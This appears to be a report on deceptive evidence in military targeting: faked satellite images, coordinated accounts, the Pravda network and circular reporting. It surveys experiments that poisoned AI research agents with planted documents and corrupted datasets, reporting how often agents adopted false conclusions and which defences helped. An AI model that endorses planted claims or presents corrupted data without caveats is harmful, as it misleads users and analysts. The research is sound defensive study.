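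Experts working for the OSCE, a European security organisation, checked pictures that supposedly proved military use. A media report had included a photograph of a tank and armed people outside what it said was the maternity hospital, and a video of an apparent soldier with an anti-tank missile on a roof. The building in the photograph had an unusual shape, easy to recognise from above. The experts compared both buildings with satellite images and found no match within a kilometre of the hospital. Of all the items in these cases, this photograph comes closest to the kind of deception that would matter for targeting, because it supposedly shows a tank outside a hospital. However, it appears to have been used to justify a strike that had already happened.

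Russian officials also called the attack a staged event. The Russian embassy in London stamped "FAKE" on two press photographs and implied that one actress had played two pregnant women. Lead Stories' *Real Patients Were Killed, Injured In Russian Bombing Of Mariupol Maternity Hospital* (2022) showed that they were two different people. One was Marianna Vyshemirskaya, a beauty blogger who was pregnant and a patient at the hospital. The claim of staging is hard to reconcile with Lavrov's account, because a staged attack would not need a military target to justify it.

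Vyshemirskaya later gave an interview to bloggers who supported the Russian side. Ber (2022), in *A new wave of old lies*, notes that she rejected parts of both sides' accounts. She doubted there had been an air strike because she had heard no plane, but military experts pointed out that aircraft can release some weapons from too far away to be heard. She also said that No. 3 had been working normally as a maternity hospital, while soldiers had taken over No. 1 in late February, possibly for the electricity from its solar panels. Her information about the soldiers came second-hand from patients who had been moved, but it means the original Russian claim about No. 1 may have been at least partly true.

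The OSCE experts concluded that No. 3 was clearly identifiable and operating as a hospital, that a Russian attack had destroyed it, and that those responsible had committed a war crime. Russia's human rights commissioner dismissed their report as containing only Ukrainian fakes, according to TASS's *OSCE report on Ukraine contains only Ukrainian fake news*.

Claims that soldiers are using civilian sites are sometimes true, so an analyst who dismissed them all as Russian propaganda would sometimes be wrong. The UN's *Report on the human rights situation in Ukraine* found that both armies had taken positions in residential areas or near civilian sites. In the village of Stara Krasnianka, Ukrainian soldiers moved into a care home on 7 March 2022 because it was close to an important road. Forces allied with Russia attacked it four days later, with 71 patients and 15 staff still inside.

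### The Tehran Times image and other views from above

An altered satellite image could add military vehicles to a clinic's car park or earthworks to a school field. The best-known recent example concerned damage to a base rather than the use of a civilian site. During the US-Israeli war with Iran in early 2026, the Tehran Times, an English-language daily aligned with the Iranian state, posted two pictures on X, labelled before and after. It said they showed an American radar in Qatar, now "completely destroyed" (Taipei Times, 2026).

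DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) reports more than 950,000 views. The site was at a US naval base in Manama, Bahrain, not in Qatar. The first picture matched a genuine Google Earth image from 10 February 2025, including the positions of the parked vehicles. In the second, buildings changed shape and new structures appeared. According to AAP FactCheck's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, Google's detection tool also found a hidden watermark that Google's AI tools add to pictures they create or edit.

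Iran had really attacked the base in Bahrain. Genuine satellite images published by Reuters and The New York Times show damage there, including to the white dome in the Tehran Times pictures, though the details differ from the fake. Missiles had also struck the American air base in Qatar. Although the picture was fake and its label named the wrong country, a reader who concluded that Iran had damaged a US radar site in the Gulf would have been roughly right.

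Forgers can also remove details from images. Wolman (2026), writing in Hebrew for the Israeli news site ynet, reported that Iranians had used similar technology to erase the damage from pictures of their own air bases and of oil refineries near Abadan. Forgers could also erase the signs of ordinary life from pictures of a civilian site.

A poorly faked image can be more convincing if it appears to come from a credible source. DW found an account on X that used the logo of MizarVision, a real satellite-intelligence company in Shanghai, and published supposed images of burning oil facilities in Qatar. The company said it had no accounts on X. In one image, the plumes of smoke were all at nearly the same stage, which suggested copying.

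Even a genuine satellite image may take local knowledge to interpret correctly. Images of al-Awda hospital in northern Gaza from December 2023 showed earth banks, roadblocks and military activity around it. Without context, they might suggest that fighters had fortified the hospital. According to the UN human rights office, Israeli tanks and troops were besieging it at the time, and Israel did not allege any hostile activity from inside.

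An army with its own satellites should rarely need a picture from X, and one that buys commercial images can get them directly from the supplier. Altered satellite images are probably a greater danger to journalists, aid groups, smaller forces and any AI system that collects pictures from the web without recording where they came from.

### How well people and software spot fakes

The known cases are the ones fact-checkers caught and wrote about, so they cannot show how often fakes go undetected. Many were crude. One picture of burning oil fields in Qatar still had the visible watermark of Google's Gemini model in its corner. Symeon Papadopoulos, who studies media verification at the Greek research institute CERTH, told DW that most people are not very familiar with satellite images and would probably miss a small change. The SalamPix photographs suggest that professionals can also miss changes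 in ordinary street scenes.

The detection tool ImageWhisperer rated that crude picture of an oil field as likely AI-generated, but with only 73% confidence. DW advised caution because such tools are known to flag genuine images. The 73% is the program's confidence about one picture, not an error rate. To judge the tool, a user would need to know what share of fakes it catches and what share of genuine pictures it wrongly flags.

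A detector's false-alarm rate matters a great deal when fakes are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 pictures are fake, and that a detector catches 90% of fakes but also flags 5% of genuine pictures. It would flag 90 fakes and miss ten, but it would also flag 495 genuine pictures, so only about 15% of its warnings would be correct. Analysts may then start to ignore the warnings, or may trust a false one and discard a genuine photograph of patients in a hospital ward.

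Watermarks are more reliable where they exist. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* describes a picture that contained Google's hidden mark. The mark could not show whether AI had invented the scene or edited a real photograph, so the fact-checkers compared the layout of the base with maps and found a mismatch, which suggested that the whole scene was generated. A picture without the mark may still be fake, since someone may have used another company's tools or put a false caption on real footage. Signed records of a picture's origin, discussed in the section on defences, have a similar gap when a picture has none.

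### When satellite companies withhold images

Checking an image against the real place requires recent pictures of that place, and these became scarcer during the Iran war. DW reported that many commercial satellite companies limited public access to detailed images to prevent their use for targeting. Hvylya's *Real satellite images vanish over the Middle East*, citing The Economist, says Planet Labs held back its high-resolution images of the region for two weeks. The private intelligence firm FACT warned that such limits could make manipulated images harder to counter.

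The limits affect some checks more than others. An archive image was enough to expose the Tehran Times because the forger had started from a public picture. An archive is much less useful for checking a claim that rocket launchers arrived in a hospital yard yesterday. A picture from last year may confirm that the yard exists, but only a new one, or someone at the hospital, can show whether the launchers are there. With a two-week delay on new images, an attack might destroy the yard before outside investigators could see how it looked on the day of the claim.

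## Coordinated accounts and the appearance of independent confirmation

An analyst who cannot get a new picture of a hospital yard may look for other people who mention rocket launchers there. Five accounts that report them seem more convincing than one, often rightly, because strangers who are lying or mistaken seldom agree on the details. But if all five repeat the same rumour, they are little better evidence than one, as with the two informants at Azizabad.

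Copies often come from people acting in good faith, such as residents passing on a warning. They can also come from coordinated inauthentic accounts, which one person or group runs while posing as unconnected people. NewsGuard's *The Who and How of Ten Years of Russian Disinformation*, a guide from a company that rates the reliability of news sites, lists common signs such as similar usernames, profile pictures and creation dates, or similar posts at similar times. A system that counts sources without tracing where each got its information will treat copies as corroboration, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

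Dekens warns that it has become harder to prove that online sources are independent, because three accounts may belong to one person and ten articles may all rewrite a single unverified claim.

### How much five posts are worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much depends on independence. It is easiest to use with odds:

*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

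The prior odds are the probability that the site is in military use divided by the probability that it is not, before the new evidence is taken into account. The posterior odds are the same ratio afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the site is in military use, divided by the probability of seeing it if the site is civilian. A likelihood ratio of 4 means the evidence is four times as likely to appear at a military site as at a civilian one. If the ratio is 1, the evidence doesn't change the odds.

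Suppose a site has a 1% chance of being in military use, or odds of 1 to 99, and five posts about launchers each have a likelihood ratio of 4. If the posts are independent, the analyst multiplies the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024, which gives 1,024 to 99, or a probability of about 91%. If all five posts repeat one report, the analyst should multiply by 4 only once, which gives odds of 4 to 99, or about 4%.

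Two posts are independent if, among sites of the same kind (all military or all civilian), seeing one does not change the chance of seeing the other. Copied posts do not meet this condition. Once a rumour is online, people are about as likely to repost it whether it is true or false, so a repost has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and adds almost no evidence. A repost can be partly independent, such as when a neighbour looks out of the window before reposting the rumour.

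The calculation so far does not account for deliberate deception. Suppose an adversary would plant this set of posts about a civilian site 5% of the time. The probability of seeing the set is then at least 5% at a civilian site and at most 100% at a military one, so the ratio for the whole set cannot exceed 100 ÷ 5, or 20. The posterior odds are therefore at most 20 to 99, and the probability that the site is military is at most about 17%.

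This limit is higher than the 4% for copies because it allows for the possibility that the posts are independent and as convincing as possible. The true figure may be much lower. If a military site would produce such a set only half the time, the ratio is at most 10 and the probability is at most about 9%. More posts do not raise the limit if the adversary is just as likely to plant fifty as five. To justify the original 91%, the analyst would need to believe that such a set appears, for any reason, at no more than about one in a thousand civilian sites.

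All these numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of how often adversaries plant such material. The calculation also assumes that a site is either wholly military or wholly civilian at the time, and that the analyst can judge how often each kind of site attracts such posts. The 5% must apply to the site in question. An adversary who badly wants a particular hospital bombed might plant posts about it half the time. The ratio would then be at most 2, and the probability only about 2%.

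The starting figure of 1% matters just as much. If analysts already think there is a 20% chance that the site is in military use, a ratio of 20 raises it to 83%. So they need to know where that earlier suspicion came from. If it came from the same posts, or from a report that drew on them, they are counting the evidence twice.

Few analysts do this calculation explicitly, but a commander who reads "multiple sources report launchers at the hospital" cannot tell whether to give the evidence a factor of 1,024 or 4.

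### The Pravda network

The best-known example of mass repetition is the Pravda network, a group of websites that translate and republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. DFRLab, a research group that studies online influence operations, reports in *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) that a French government agency exposed the network in 2024 and attributed it to Tigerweb, an IT company in Crimea. The European Union sanctioned the company in 2025.

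NewsGuard counts 280 sites in 49 languages and estimates that in 2025 they published about 6.3 million articles advancing 115 false claims. The usual figure for 2024 is 3.6 million, which Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) attributes to the American Sunlight Project, another research group. These counts are rough. *Link by link* (2025), by the extremism and disinformation research organisation ISD, gives a total of 5.8 million articles from 87 sites since 2014, which is hard to reconcile with NewsGuard's figure for 2025 alone.

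A story from February 2026 shows how one source can look like many. Radio Prima, a local Belgian station that mostly covers entertainment, published a short article about a supposed telephone call between Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and Belgium's prime minister, in which Zelenskyy supposedly described the situation at the front as catastrophic. The article gave almost no information about its sources. DFRLab found that nine Telegram channels and twenty Pravda sites carried the story on 3 February, in 11 languages. Some of the sites also cited Russian war correspondents on Telegram, which made the story appear to have further sources. No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, and DFRLab concluded that it probably never took place. A program that counted publications would have found 30, even though the links led back to one article.

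It is less certain that the network's operators have AI systems in mind. In the NewsGuard report *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) say that the network publishes to influence chatbots rather than human readers. They cite John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive and propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan runs a different group of websites, so his speech shows that people in Russian propaganda had the idea, not that Tigerweb was acting on it. The network also has the simpler use of giving European readers access to Russian outlets that the EU has banned. The volume of its output and the many machine translations make an AI audience likely, and the operators could easily have both aims.

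### Whether the repetition works

For its March 2025 report, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims that the network had spread. According to Gizmodo's *Russia Is Grooming Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources*, the chatbots repeated the claims in about 34% of answers, debunked them in 48% and gave no real answer in 18%. Seven of the ten cited specific Pravda articles.

Mitzi Perdue, in an opinion piece for the think tank CEPA, explains such results by saying that "algorithms interpret volume as validation". If she is right, chatbots are making the mistake in the 91% calculation. But NewsGuard's percentages measure only how often chatbots repeated the claims. Testing whether volume was the cause would require comparing claims the network published thousands of times with similar claims it published only a few times.

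Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, offer a different explanation based on data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches the web about such a topic finds mostly poor sources and uses them for lack of better ones. In that case, a single false article might do as much harm as a thousand.

In April 2025, researchers in Manchester and Bern put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used the site to support the claim. Of the 34, 14 came from highly specific questions that NewsGuard had used, and 20 came from questions that the researchers wrote to match details in Pravda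 stories about biological laboratories. The researchers argue that if flooding the web had worked in general, citations should also have appeared in answers to broader questions.

They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions or its rules for classifying answers, for choosing obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, since it offers AI developers data on false claims.

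The rival study has weaknesses, most of which it acknowledges. It tested chatbots from spring 2025, and its 416 answers come from only 13 questions. Asking the same chatbot the same question again is a little like counting a repost, so the study contains much less independent evidence than the total suggests. The study also accepts that a propagandist could target data voids on purpose, but doubts that the Pravda network does, because the network republishes whatever pro-Kremlin sources produce, including stories that Western media cover heavily.

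Their explanation is reassuring for someone who asks a chatbot about a famous falsehood, but less so for targeting. A claim that fighters moved into a particular village clinic last night will almost always fall into a data void, because no newspaper has written about the clinic and its staff may have no internet connection. A military system may have drone footage or intercepted calls to fill the gap, but its public evidence could be so limited that a few false posts make up most of it.

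Most of the newest measurements concern questions of this sort. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), published in October by a group that tracks disinformation, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral did so in 48% (about 34% of all its answers).

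One of GDI's questions is close to what a targeting cell might ask. Russia's defence ministry had announced the capture of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village, but according to GDI, Russian forces had not taken it. GDI asked Mistral about it eight times. Some answers said there was no evidence, some gave the claim with a warning, some attributed it to the ministry without comment, and some stated it as fact. Claude attributed the claim to the ministry and added that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the ministry, so a reader would know to treat the reports as one source.

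Other recent studies found lower rates with different questions. The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda group that poses as a human-rights organisation. InternetUA reported in July 2026 that about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without naming their source, and 52% refuted them. NewsGuard's regular audits, which cover false news of all kinds, found that the leading chatbots repeated it 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025 (*AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, 2025), and more than 28% in January 2026 (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026).

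These rates range from 5% to about 70%, and the choice of questions probably explains more of the difference than the choice of model. None of the studies isolates the effect of repetition. The lack of better sources is the better-supported explanation for what chatbots do, but repetition may still contribute. Lawfare describes how the two can work together. Propagandists spread a story across fringe sites until it makes up for the missing coverage, and chatbots then find and summarize it.

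The studies also don't settle whether the false claims reach chatbots through training or through web search. Some developers take the risk to training data seriously. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the makers of a multilingual model removed the Pravda network's sites from its training data. But Claude's answer about Volnoye drew on July 2026 reports it had found online, so the answer is a case of content poisoning, or at least of ordinary propaganda with the same effect. Experiments that plant false evidence for research agents, covered in the next section, can test the web-search route directly.

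### How false claims gain respectable carriers

Circular reporting occurs when information seems to come from several independent sources but actually comes from one. In its purest form, a claim returns to the person who first made it, who mistakes it for confirmation. This can happen without anyone intending it, such as when a journalist links to a claim on an aggregator site, an encyclopedia editor cites the journalist, and an AI system summarizes both.

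ISD identified 919 outside sites that linked to Pravda network articles between July 2024 and July 2025, and reviewed one page from each of the 303 that published in English. The writer treated the Pravda article as credible on 81% of those pages, and explained that it belonged to a Russia-aligned operation on only 3%. Most of the pages were commentary, but The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes were among the outlets that treated a Pravda link as a legitimate source. Even a writer who links to an article to refute it can help it rank higher in search results, because search engines treat links as a sign that a page is worth showing.

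Wikipedia also links to the Pravda network. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found 1,907 links on 1,672 pages in 44 languages. Nearly 80% of the links were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions, and only 133 were in English. Many supported biographies or lists of events, so a link does not mean the page contains a falsehood. But analysts who follow the war in Ukraine and developers who train language models are likely to use the Russian and Ukrainian editions.

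This weakens the common safeguard of having a person check what the software found. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for an Israeli security institute, Hershkovitz (2026) warns that analysts and AI systems may reason from the same corrupted sources. If an analyst confirms an AI summary by reading the Wikipedia page that the AI used, the check adds no independent evidence. Hershkovitz also notes that the user may never see the original false material, only a search result or summary based on it.

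Ordinary habits erase much of the evidence of where a claim came from. Dekens describes people who share a screenshot without a link, so that nobody can find the original post or see whether its author deleted it. Translators drop words such as "reportedly", and the claim sounds more certain with each translation. Someone saves a false page in a web archive, and the archived copy looks more official than the original. An AI tool condenses several weak sources into one confident sentence, which someone else then quotes as a source. By then the wording has changed so much that a search for the original phrase may find nothing.

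Blocking the first site to publish a false claim may therefore come too late to stop it from spreading. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number that agreed with the false claim barely changed, at 10 in one version of the test and 13 in the other. The claims may have reached Claude through sites that were not on the list, although 34 answers are too few to be sure.

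Secrecy makes the origin of a claim even harder to find. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports about a supposed agreement by Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. The CIA and other agencies used them in their assessments. Britain then said publicly that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, and President George W. Bush cited the British statement in January 2003. Britain has maintained that it had separate evidence, but the three reports given to the CIA all depended on one set of forged documents. Copies of the documents reached the US embassy in Rome in October 2002, but for months the CIA did not check whether they were genuine. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received them, it quickly identified them as forgeries, partly because one document gave the day as Wednesday for a date that fell on a Friday. The CIA withdrew all three reports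 in April 2003, after the invasion of Iraq had begun.

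## What happens when AI research agents read planted evidence

The three CIA reports on Niger shared one forged source, but nobody could tell that from the reports alone. An AI system can create the same problem within a single run. Most published experiments on planted evidence test research agents, which search the web and write a sourced report. They are the civilian counterpart of AI agents used in intelligence work. The researchers kept their false material off the public web and showed it only to the agents.

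### From the question to the finished report

Suppose someone asks an agent whether the invented hospital from the first section is still treating patients. The agent first splits the question into smaller ones, such as which wards are open, who controls the district, and whether anyone has reported soldiers in the building. The last question is reasonable, but a search for soldiers at the hospital will mostly return pages that mention them and may never turn up a post about a crowded maternity ward.

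The search returns titles and short extracts, and the agent may read no further. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) report in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that their agents usually saw only about 25 words of a Reddit discussion, because Reddit blocks the simple requests these agents use to fetch pages. Such an extract can easily leave out the reply in which a nurse denies the rumour.

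The agent then takes notes on what it has found. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares how two open-source programs do this. DeerFlow keeps the documents it retrieves and passes them to the component that writes the report. WebThinker condenses them into shorter notes, then drafts and edits the report one section at a time. Condensing saves space but can remove a claim's source or the doubt attached to it. For example, a resident may post that, according to a cousin, there might be soldiers in the basement. The agent may note that there are soldiers in the basement, citing a local resident, and then state in its report that soldiers are using the basement, with a link that few readers will open.

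Agents can also add credentials that a source never had. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) reports an experiment in which one agent described a corrupted dataset as pre-registered, meaning that its creators had published their research plan in advance, although nothing in the dataset's description indicated this.

### How often a planted claim reaches the conclusion

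Zhu and colleagues measured the false-conclusion adoption rate, the share of an agent's finished reports that endorse a planted false conclusion. Reports that mention the conclusion only to refute it do not count. The team took 100 research questions from an existing benchmark and used an AI model to write a false conclusion and supporting documents for each. For a question about simulating electric fields around a catalyst, for example, the documents described a software feature that does not exist. People checked that every conclusion was false. The AI model that wrote the documents also judged the reports, and its verdicts matched those of human judges in 99.7% of a sample of 300.

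DeerFlow and WebThinker each ran with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro, for six combinations in total. An average of 54.7% of reports reached a false conclusion with one planted document, compared with 0% without any. The 0% is unsurprising, because an agent is unlikely to invent the same nonexistent software feature by itself, but it shows that the planted documents caused the false conclusions.

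Adding more documents barely changed the average, which was 59.5% with two, 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. Chance could account for differences this small. Unlike the studies of the Pravda network, this experiment changed only the number of documents. Under the probability calculation in the previous section, the agents should discount copies. The flat result may not show that they did, because they had already given the first document far too much weight.

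Repetition did affect Google's commercial agent, Gemini Deep Research, whose adoption rate rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three, then levelled off. The team could not alter the agent's web search, so they supplied the documents through its interface for local sources and left the web search on. The agent may treat files from its user differently from pages it finds online, so these rates are not directly comparable with the others.

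Agents were also more likely to adopt the false conclusion when the documents seemed to come from leading institutions. Across the six open-source combinations, they did so in 61.0% of reports, compared with 46.2% when the documents seemed to come from obscure institutions. Gemini's rates were 54% and 8%. The open-source agents adopted the conclusion in 61.0% of reports when the documents were written like academic papers, compared with 53.0% for blogs, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for social-media posts. The social-media posts, which seem closest to the material in earlier sections, carried the name of a prestigious institution, so 37.5% is not an estimate for anonymous accounts.

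Adoption depended most on when the documents arrived. It averaged 40.5% when they appeared in the first search results, 44.2% when they appeared partway through, and 85.5% when they appeared after the last search, just before the agent wrote its report. WebThinker's adoption rate was much lower than DeerFlow's when the documents arrived at the start (27.7% against 53.3%) but slightly higher when they arrived at the end (87.7% against 83.3%). WebThinker had probably been losing early false claims among its notes, or replacing them with later findings, rather than recognising them as false. An outsider normally cannot control when an agent reads a page, so the 85.5% figure mainly indicates how little agents check while writing.

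A planted claim must also reach the agent in the first place. Zhang and colleagues studied this step with 176 questions on everyday matters such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. They used three other open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Sites where members of the public can write, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, supplied 17–23% of the pages the agents retrieved. The researchers then added a short recommendation for an invented product or business to the agent's copy of one such page. They measured how often the text reached the agent and how often the finished report named the invention. The overall rate is the product of the two:

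*share of all reports that name it = share of runs in which the text reaches the agent × share of those runs in which the report names it*

No report named the invented business unless the agent had received the planted text, so multiplying the share of runs in which the text arrived by the mention rate in those runs gives the overall mention rate. For STORM, the text arrived in 76.2% of runs and 48.6% of the reports from those runs named the business, which is about 37% of all its reports. Across the three agents, the text arrived in 57–76% of runs, and the mention rate was 38–51% when it arrived and 22–37% over all runs. The paper's abstract gives the higher, conditional range, which readers could easily mistake for the overall one. A report can also name a business without endorsing it, so a mention is a weaker outcome than adoption.

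When the agents received whole discussion threads instead of short extracts, the added text made up at most 4% of what they retrieved, but the conditional mention rates were still 30–53%.

All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old. The researchers did not attack the commercial agents, for the ethical reason that doing so would have meant putting false text on the live web. They only counted the citations in those agents' reports. Public-contribution sites supplied 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations and 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's. Exposure may therefore vary greatly between products, although an agent can also use pages that it does not cite.

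*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a televised consumer investigation from March 2026 in which investigators invented a fitness tracker and posted false reviews of it online. Several chatbots then listed the tracker among their top recommendations.

False evidence can also be a table of numbers. Gyevnár and colleagues placed corrupted versions of genuine datasets where agents could find them and ran 450 trials on five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars. They tested Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The agents retrieved the corrupted data in 84% of trials and presented findings from it without a caveat in 49.6%. Codex did so in 31% of its trials, Claude Code in 55% and Gemini CLI in 62%.

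The agents flagged a problem in only 27 trials (6%), and in 23 of those they attributed it to error rather than manipulation. Corrupting the data in either direction worked about equally well, so the models' prior knowledge of these topics gave little protection. Some agents questioned the genuine dataset's methods because the corrupted dataset's description had criticized those methods. The topics were all social questions on which experts disagree, and agents might be harder to mislead on settled questions.

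### Why agents accept claims that models can recognise as false

Zhu and colleagues also gave each planted document to five models with search tools and asked them to check it. All five judged every document in the final set to be misleading. The agents then ran on three of these models and often adopted the false conclusions.

The verdict was unanimous partly because the team revised any document that one of the five models had accepted, and kept only those that all five rejected. This was to make sure that no planted claim was accidentally true. The result therefore doesn't measure how often the models detect false documents, and they might well have missed others. But the agents did fail on documents that their own models had correctly rejected.

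The most likely explanation is that the agents seldom check whether a document is true. They are working on a report and the document supplies an answer they can use, whereas a model told to check a document has only that task. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) found a similar gap. When researchers asked directly, most models called an invented concept fake in 62–95% of trials, but they seem to have recognized it as fake far less often while working as agents.

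*DRNOISE* (2026) tests agents on 100 questions that they can answer only by combining several records. One question is which supplier held a valid safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. The researchers then added a single ordinary-looking summary that named the wrong supplier. Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points across four models that had done well without such summaries.

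GPT-5.4 answered all 100 questions correctly when the researchers gave it the full records, and 91 when they added the false summary. When it had to search for the records itself, with the false summary among them, it answered only 12 correctly. The model could usually resolve the conflict when given all the evidence, but as an agent it often stopped searching too soon. The false summary cut its average number of searches from 7.1 to 4.5, and the number of questions for which it found a complete chain of records from 45 to 16.

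Stopping early doesn't fully explain the failures. GPT-5.4 found at least one true record for every question. In two of the three failed runs examined in detail, the agent gave the false answer after retrieving records that refuted it.

Bi and colleagues gave ten shopping agents the same false product claims in three forms, from bare assertions to pages with supporting evidence such as ratings and certificates. The agents recognised the evidence as false less often when it seemed better supported. This is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' finding that extra documents had a small effect, because Bi and colleagues kept the number of pages constant and varied only how well supported the claims appeared.

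### Defences in the experiments

Most of the teams tried to reduce the failures with instructions or additional checks. The table compares results within each experiment. The experiments measured different outcomes, so the rows cannot be used to rank the defences.

| Experiment | Defence | Outcome | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues (DeerFlow) | Instruction to verify evidence | Report adopts false conclusion | 60–76% | 37–57% |
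| Zhu and colleagues (DeerFlow) | Second agent checks the report | Report adopts false conclusion | 60–76% | 20–58% |
| Zhu and colleagues (DeerFlow) | Both | Report adopts false conclusion | 60–76% | 15–62% |
| *DRNOISE* (GPT-5.4) | General instruction to verify | Correct answer changes to the planted one | 84% | 69% |
| *DRNOISE* (GPT-5.4) | Instruction to check summaries against records | Correct answer changes to the planted one | 84% | 20–21% |
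| Gyevnár and colleagues | Instruction to act as a rigorous scientist | Corrupted data affects findings, with or without caveats | 77% | 55% |
| Gyevnár and colleagues | The same, plus an audit of each dataset's origin | Corrupted data affects findings, with or without caveats | 77% | 9% |

General advice to be careful helped only moderately. The more specific instructions in *DRNOISE* worked much better, but they were written with advance knowledge that the false claim would appear in a summary. Bi and colleagues found that agents checked more often when given cautionary instructions, but rarely corrected themselves after checking if they had already accepted a false claim.

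Planted documents can also mislead a second agent that checks the first agent's work. With Intern-S1-Pro, DeerFlow adopted the false conclusion in 57% of reports with the instruction alone, 58% with the second agent's check alone, and 62% with both. The second agent searched the same collection as the first, so it could find the planted documents again and treat them as confirmation.

The audit by Gyevnár and colleagues worked best. It checked whether credible papers had used a dataset, whether other people seemed to trust it, whether its numbers looked odd, whether it agreed with related data, and whether someone might have manipulated it. In 150 trials with the audit, no agent presented corrupted findings without a caveat, and agents flagged the corrupted data in 77% of them. Disagreement with related data was the strongest predictor of a high-risk rating, followed by odd numbers.

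Zero failures in 150 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%. The team also corrupted the data before designing the audit, so the trials included no attempts to evade it, which a real adversary would probably make.

Zhang and colleagues had less success with software that looks for unnatural text. The planted passages were more fluent than genuine posts, so a filter would have tended to discard the genuine ones. Blocking every site where the public can write stopped the attack and lowered the average quality score of the reports only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, though the researchers warn that this score is not very sensitive to the choice of sources. For the hospital, blocking those sites would also discard posts from patients and their relatives, which may be the best public evidence that the hospital is still working.

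### What carries over to intelligence agents

An AI agent used for military intelligence probably shares this weakness, because it also searches for material, condenses it and combines it into a conclusion, and may use a claim without checking where it came from. But none of these percentages is an estimate for a military system, because how often such a system would reach a wrong conclusion about a real building depends on differences that the experiments did not test.

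Access to classified sources is the most important difference. Drone footage or an intercepted call may contradict a false post, and an adversary can't easily alter them. But true evidence was also available in *DRNOISE*, and the agent often failed to use it. It did much better when the true answer was as easy to find as the false one. GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63 out of 100 after the researchers replaced one chain of records with a report that stated the right answer.

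A no-strike list does not directly show whether fighters are using a site, because a listed hospital can still have fighters inside. The agent would need evidence of what people are doing there that is as clear and recent as the planted claim. If the classified sources cover only the roof and the road, the planted claim may be the only direct statement about the basement.

The experiments with apparent sources also suggest that agents give some weight to an institution's name, so a post may persuade an agent more once an analyst has copied it into an official report. This is an inference, because none of the experiments used official intelligence reports.

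The researchers scored the agents' reports but did not test whether trained analysts, who provide another check, would have believed them. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which ten cybersecurity professionals judged fabricated and genuine threat reports to be true at similar rates. The fabricated reports came from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards. Ten people are too few to support a general conclusion, but the result is a reason not to assume that experts will detect fabricated reports.

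Military systems may also use different models, and a more capable model is not necessarily safer. Of the three models Zhu and colleagues ran in their open-source agents, the one that ranked second on a general index of ability had the lowest adoption rate in both programs. All the experiments predate the flagship models of late 2026. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (October 2026) studies how 540 invented claims spread, and its models include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, which are among the newest in this research. Each group has one agent that fabricates claims and five honest ones, which resembles a network of agents that read one another's work, but the claims concern subjects such as entertainment, commerce and science. The Global Disinformation Index's test of Claude Sonnet 5 on the supposed capture of Volnoye, described in the previous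 section, came closer to a military question but covered only one village.

Research on AI for open-source intelligence has hardly examined the problem of planted evidence. In their July 2026 survey, Palmieri and colleagues reviewed 74 studies, 37 of them directly about open-source intelligence or related investigations. They divided the uses into nine areas and found no work in any of them on resisting deliberate deception. Developers had tested their agents only on material they assumed was genuine. Two papers proposed systems for military use but reported no tests.

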